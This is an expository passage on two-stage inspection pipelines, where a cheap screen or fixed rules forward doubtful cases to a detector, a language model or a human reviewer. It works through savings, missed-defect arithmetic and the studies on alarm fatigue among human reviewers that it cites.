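Hossen and colleagues measured these quantities on a small, inexpensive computer for fabric mills. A simple screening model checked every image and passed only the suspicious ones to a full detector. On 249 images, the screen flagged all 20 defective ones and 113 of the 229 good ones, so p = 0.080 + 0.920 × 0.493 = 0.534. About 85% of the forwarded images were false alarms.

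The screen took roughly half as long as the detector, so the two stages saved only 5.1% of the computing time. The saving would hardly grow if defects were rarer, because the screen would still forward half of the images if only 1% were defective. A lower false-alarm rate would increase it much more. The researchers project a saving of 41% if the screen flagged only 5% of good images and still caught the defects, but they didn't test whether it could.

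The two-stage system processed 1.36 times as many images per second as the detector alone, but 91% of the time saved came from loading images while the models were running. The detector alone could load images the same way, and would then probably be faster than the two-stage system.

A language-model pipeline can gain more from staging because a check in ordinary code uses almost no compute compared with a model call. Even a screen that forwards 53% of cases to the model would save nearly half of the calls.

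Li, Chen and Yang (2026), in *UACR*, tested a two-step pipeline on four public sets of product photographs. A small detector gives each image an anomaly score. If the score is clearly below the alarm threshold for that product, the image passes. Images that trigger an alarm or are borderline go to a language model, which compares them with three photographs of normal products and can overrule the detector.

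| Design | Accuracy | Images sent to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector alone | 83.5% | 0% |
| Language model alone, without extra training | 80.0% | 100% |
| Staged by visual complexity | 88.0% | 78% |
| Staged by the detector's uncertainty | 93.2% | 45% |

Staging by uncertainty also took at least 32.6% less time than sending every image to the language model. The accuracy comparison is uneven, though, because Li and colleagues trained the language model on inspection examples for both staged versions but not for the version that uses it alone. Sending every image to the trained model would show whether staging reduces accuracy. The gain over the small detector shrinks from 9.7 to 3.8 points when normal and defective images count equally, so most of the gain probably came from the more common class.

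Fixed rules can settle clear cases at both extremes, those that need inspection and those that are normal. *An Agentic AI Pipeline for Appliance-Level Energy Anomaly Detection and LLM-Driven Recommendations* (Falouz, Elmir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors office appliances. If an appliance has been completely inactive for several days, the rules return "inspect now". If an anomaly's statistics lie within the appliance's historical range, the rules close the case as normal. A language model diagnoses only the remaining cases, and the system limits the number of calls per run. Each appliance has its own alarm threshold, because a single threshold either produced too many alerts about the microwave or missed real faults in the fridge.

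Staging can increase the number of missed defects, because a defect that the first stage accepts never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of defects and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. In return, the second stage can remove false alarms, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### A person as the last stage

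Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Alarms to Probabilities*, found such shared mistakes on a production line for refrigerator compressors. Several detectors analysed the vibration of 46,023 units and raised alarms on 8.9%. The factory had originally given the highest priority mostly to units that two of the detectors both flagged. When a reviewer listened to the recordings, only 21% of these units seemed faulty, compared with 40% of those flagged by a third detector alone. The first two detectors both reacted to knocks from outside and corrupted recordings.

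The formula assumes that every review costs the same, but a factory has only so many inspectors. This factory set limits based on staffing: at most 1% of production could be flagged for immediate action, 3% for review by the end of the shift, and 9% for all alarms combined. Feng and colleagues rewrote the priorities to fit these limits. On the data they used to write the new rules, about 67% of high-priority units, 27% of medium-priority units and 17% of low-priority units were faulty.

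They also had the reviewer check 200 units that the system had passed. After correcting for the reviewer's errors, they estimated that 4 to 10% of the passed units were faulty, including those that needed a new recording. That is about 1,700 to 4,100 units, compared with roughly 950 faulty units among the alarms. Without this audit, the factory would have had no estimate of its missed-defect rate and could not have used the cost formula.

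To keep the estimates current, Feng and colleagues recommend checking about 50 units per priority level in every batch on each production line. They also recommend testing the reviewer every three months with about 40 recordings, half of them from units with deliberately built-in faults.

### How reviewers respond to frequent false alarms

Reviewers may stop examining every alarm if most are false. Researchers call this the "cry-wolf" effect, a central part of alarm fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real.

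This habit could reverse the earlier comparison. Suppose the reviewers can't tell real alarms from false ones and simply match their response rate to the share of real alarms:

| Design | Defects flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Defects that reviewers act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 50 | 9.5% | about 5 |
| Single prompt | 40 | 29.6% | about 12 |

The pipeline flags more defects, but the reviewers would stop fewer of them.

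Reviewers of print files can do better than this because they can check the evidence. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how much such a check helps in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In four experiments, 256 people did a simulated quality-control task while working on other tasks. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real. When half or fewer of the alarms were real and participants couldn't check them, most participants ignored many of them. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took more effort. Adding another task changed how people responded, so a reviewer with other duties may behave differently from one who only checks files.

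Professionals ignore alarms too. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, had about 100 airport screeners examine X-ray images with the help of an explosives detector. The detector found 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. Because only 4.2% of the images contained bombs, it classified 90% of the images correctly, but only about 27% of its alarms were real. When electronic devices stayed inside the bags, which made the images harder to read, the screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the detector had missed, because they relied on the absence of an alarm. Huegli and colleagues recommend a further search of every bag that triggers an alarm, so that a screener can't dismiss the alarm from the image alone.

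Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower or less likely to respond to the real ones. They often acted before the warning came, so they weren't depending on it. A reviewer who sees only flagged files does depend on the flags. False alarms can also burden people who keep responding to them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a later study of similar warnings, found that nearly all were false, and 73% of the 26 controllers surveyed reported a higher workload.

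Reviewers can also misjudge alarms that they examine carefully. Feng and colleagues gave their reviewer 50 difficult recordings, half from units with deliberately built-in faults. Among the recordings that the reviewer could decide on, the reviewer recognised 19 of 21 faulty units but cleared only 8 of 19 normal ones. When a reviewer fails to clear a normal unit, the false alarm can waste a good part as well as the review time.

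Airports measure their screeners' performance during normal work by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. This also raises the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2 to 4%. A workshop could similarly add print files known to be defective to the review queue and count how many the reviewers stop.
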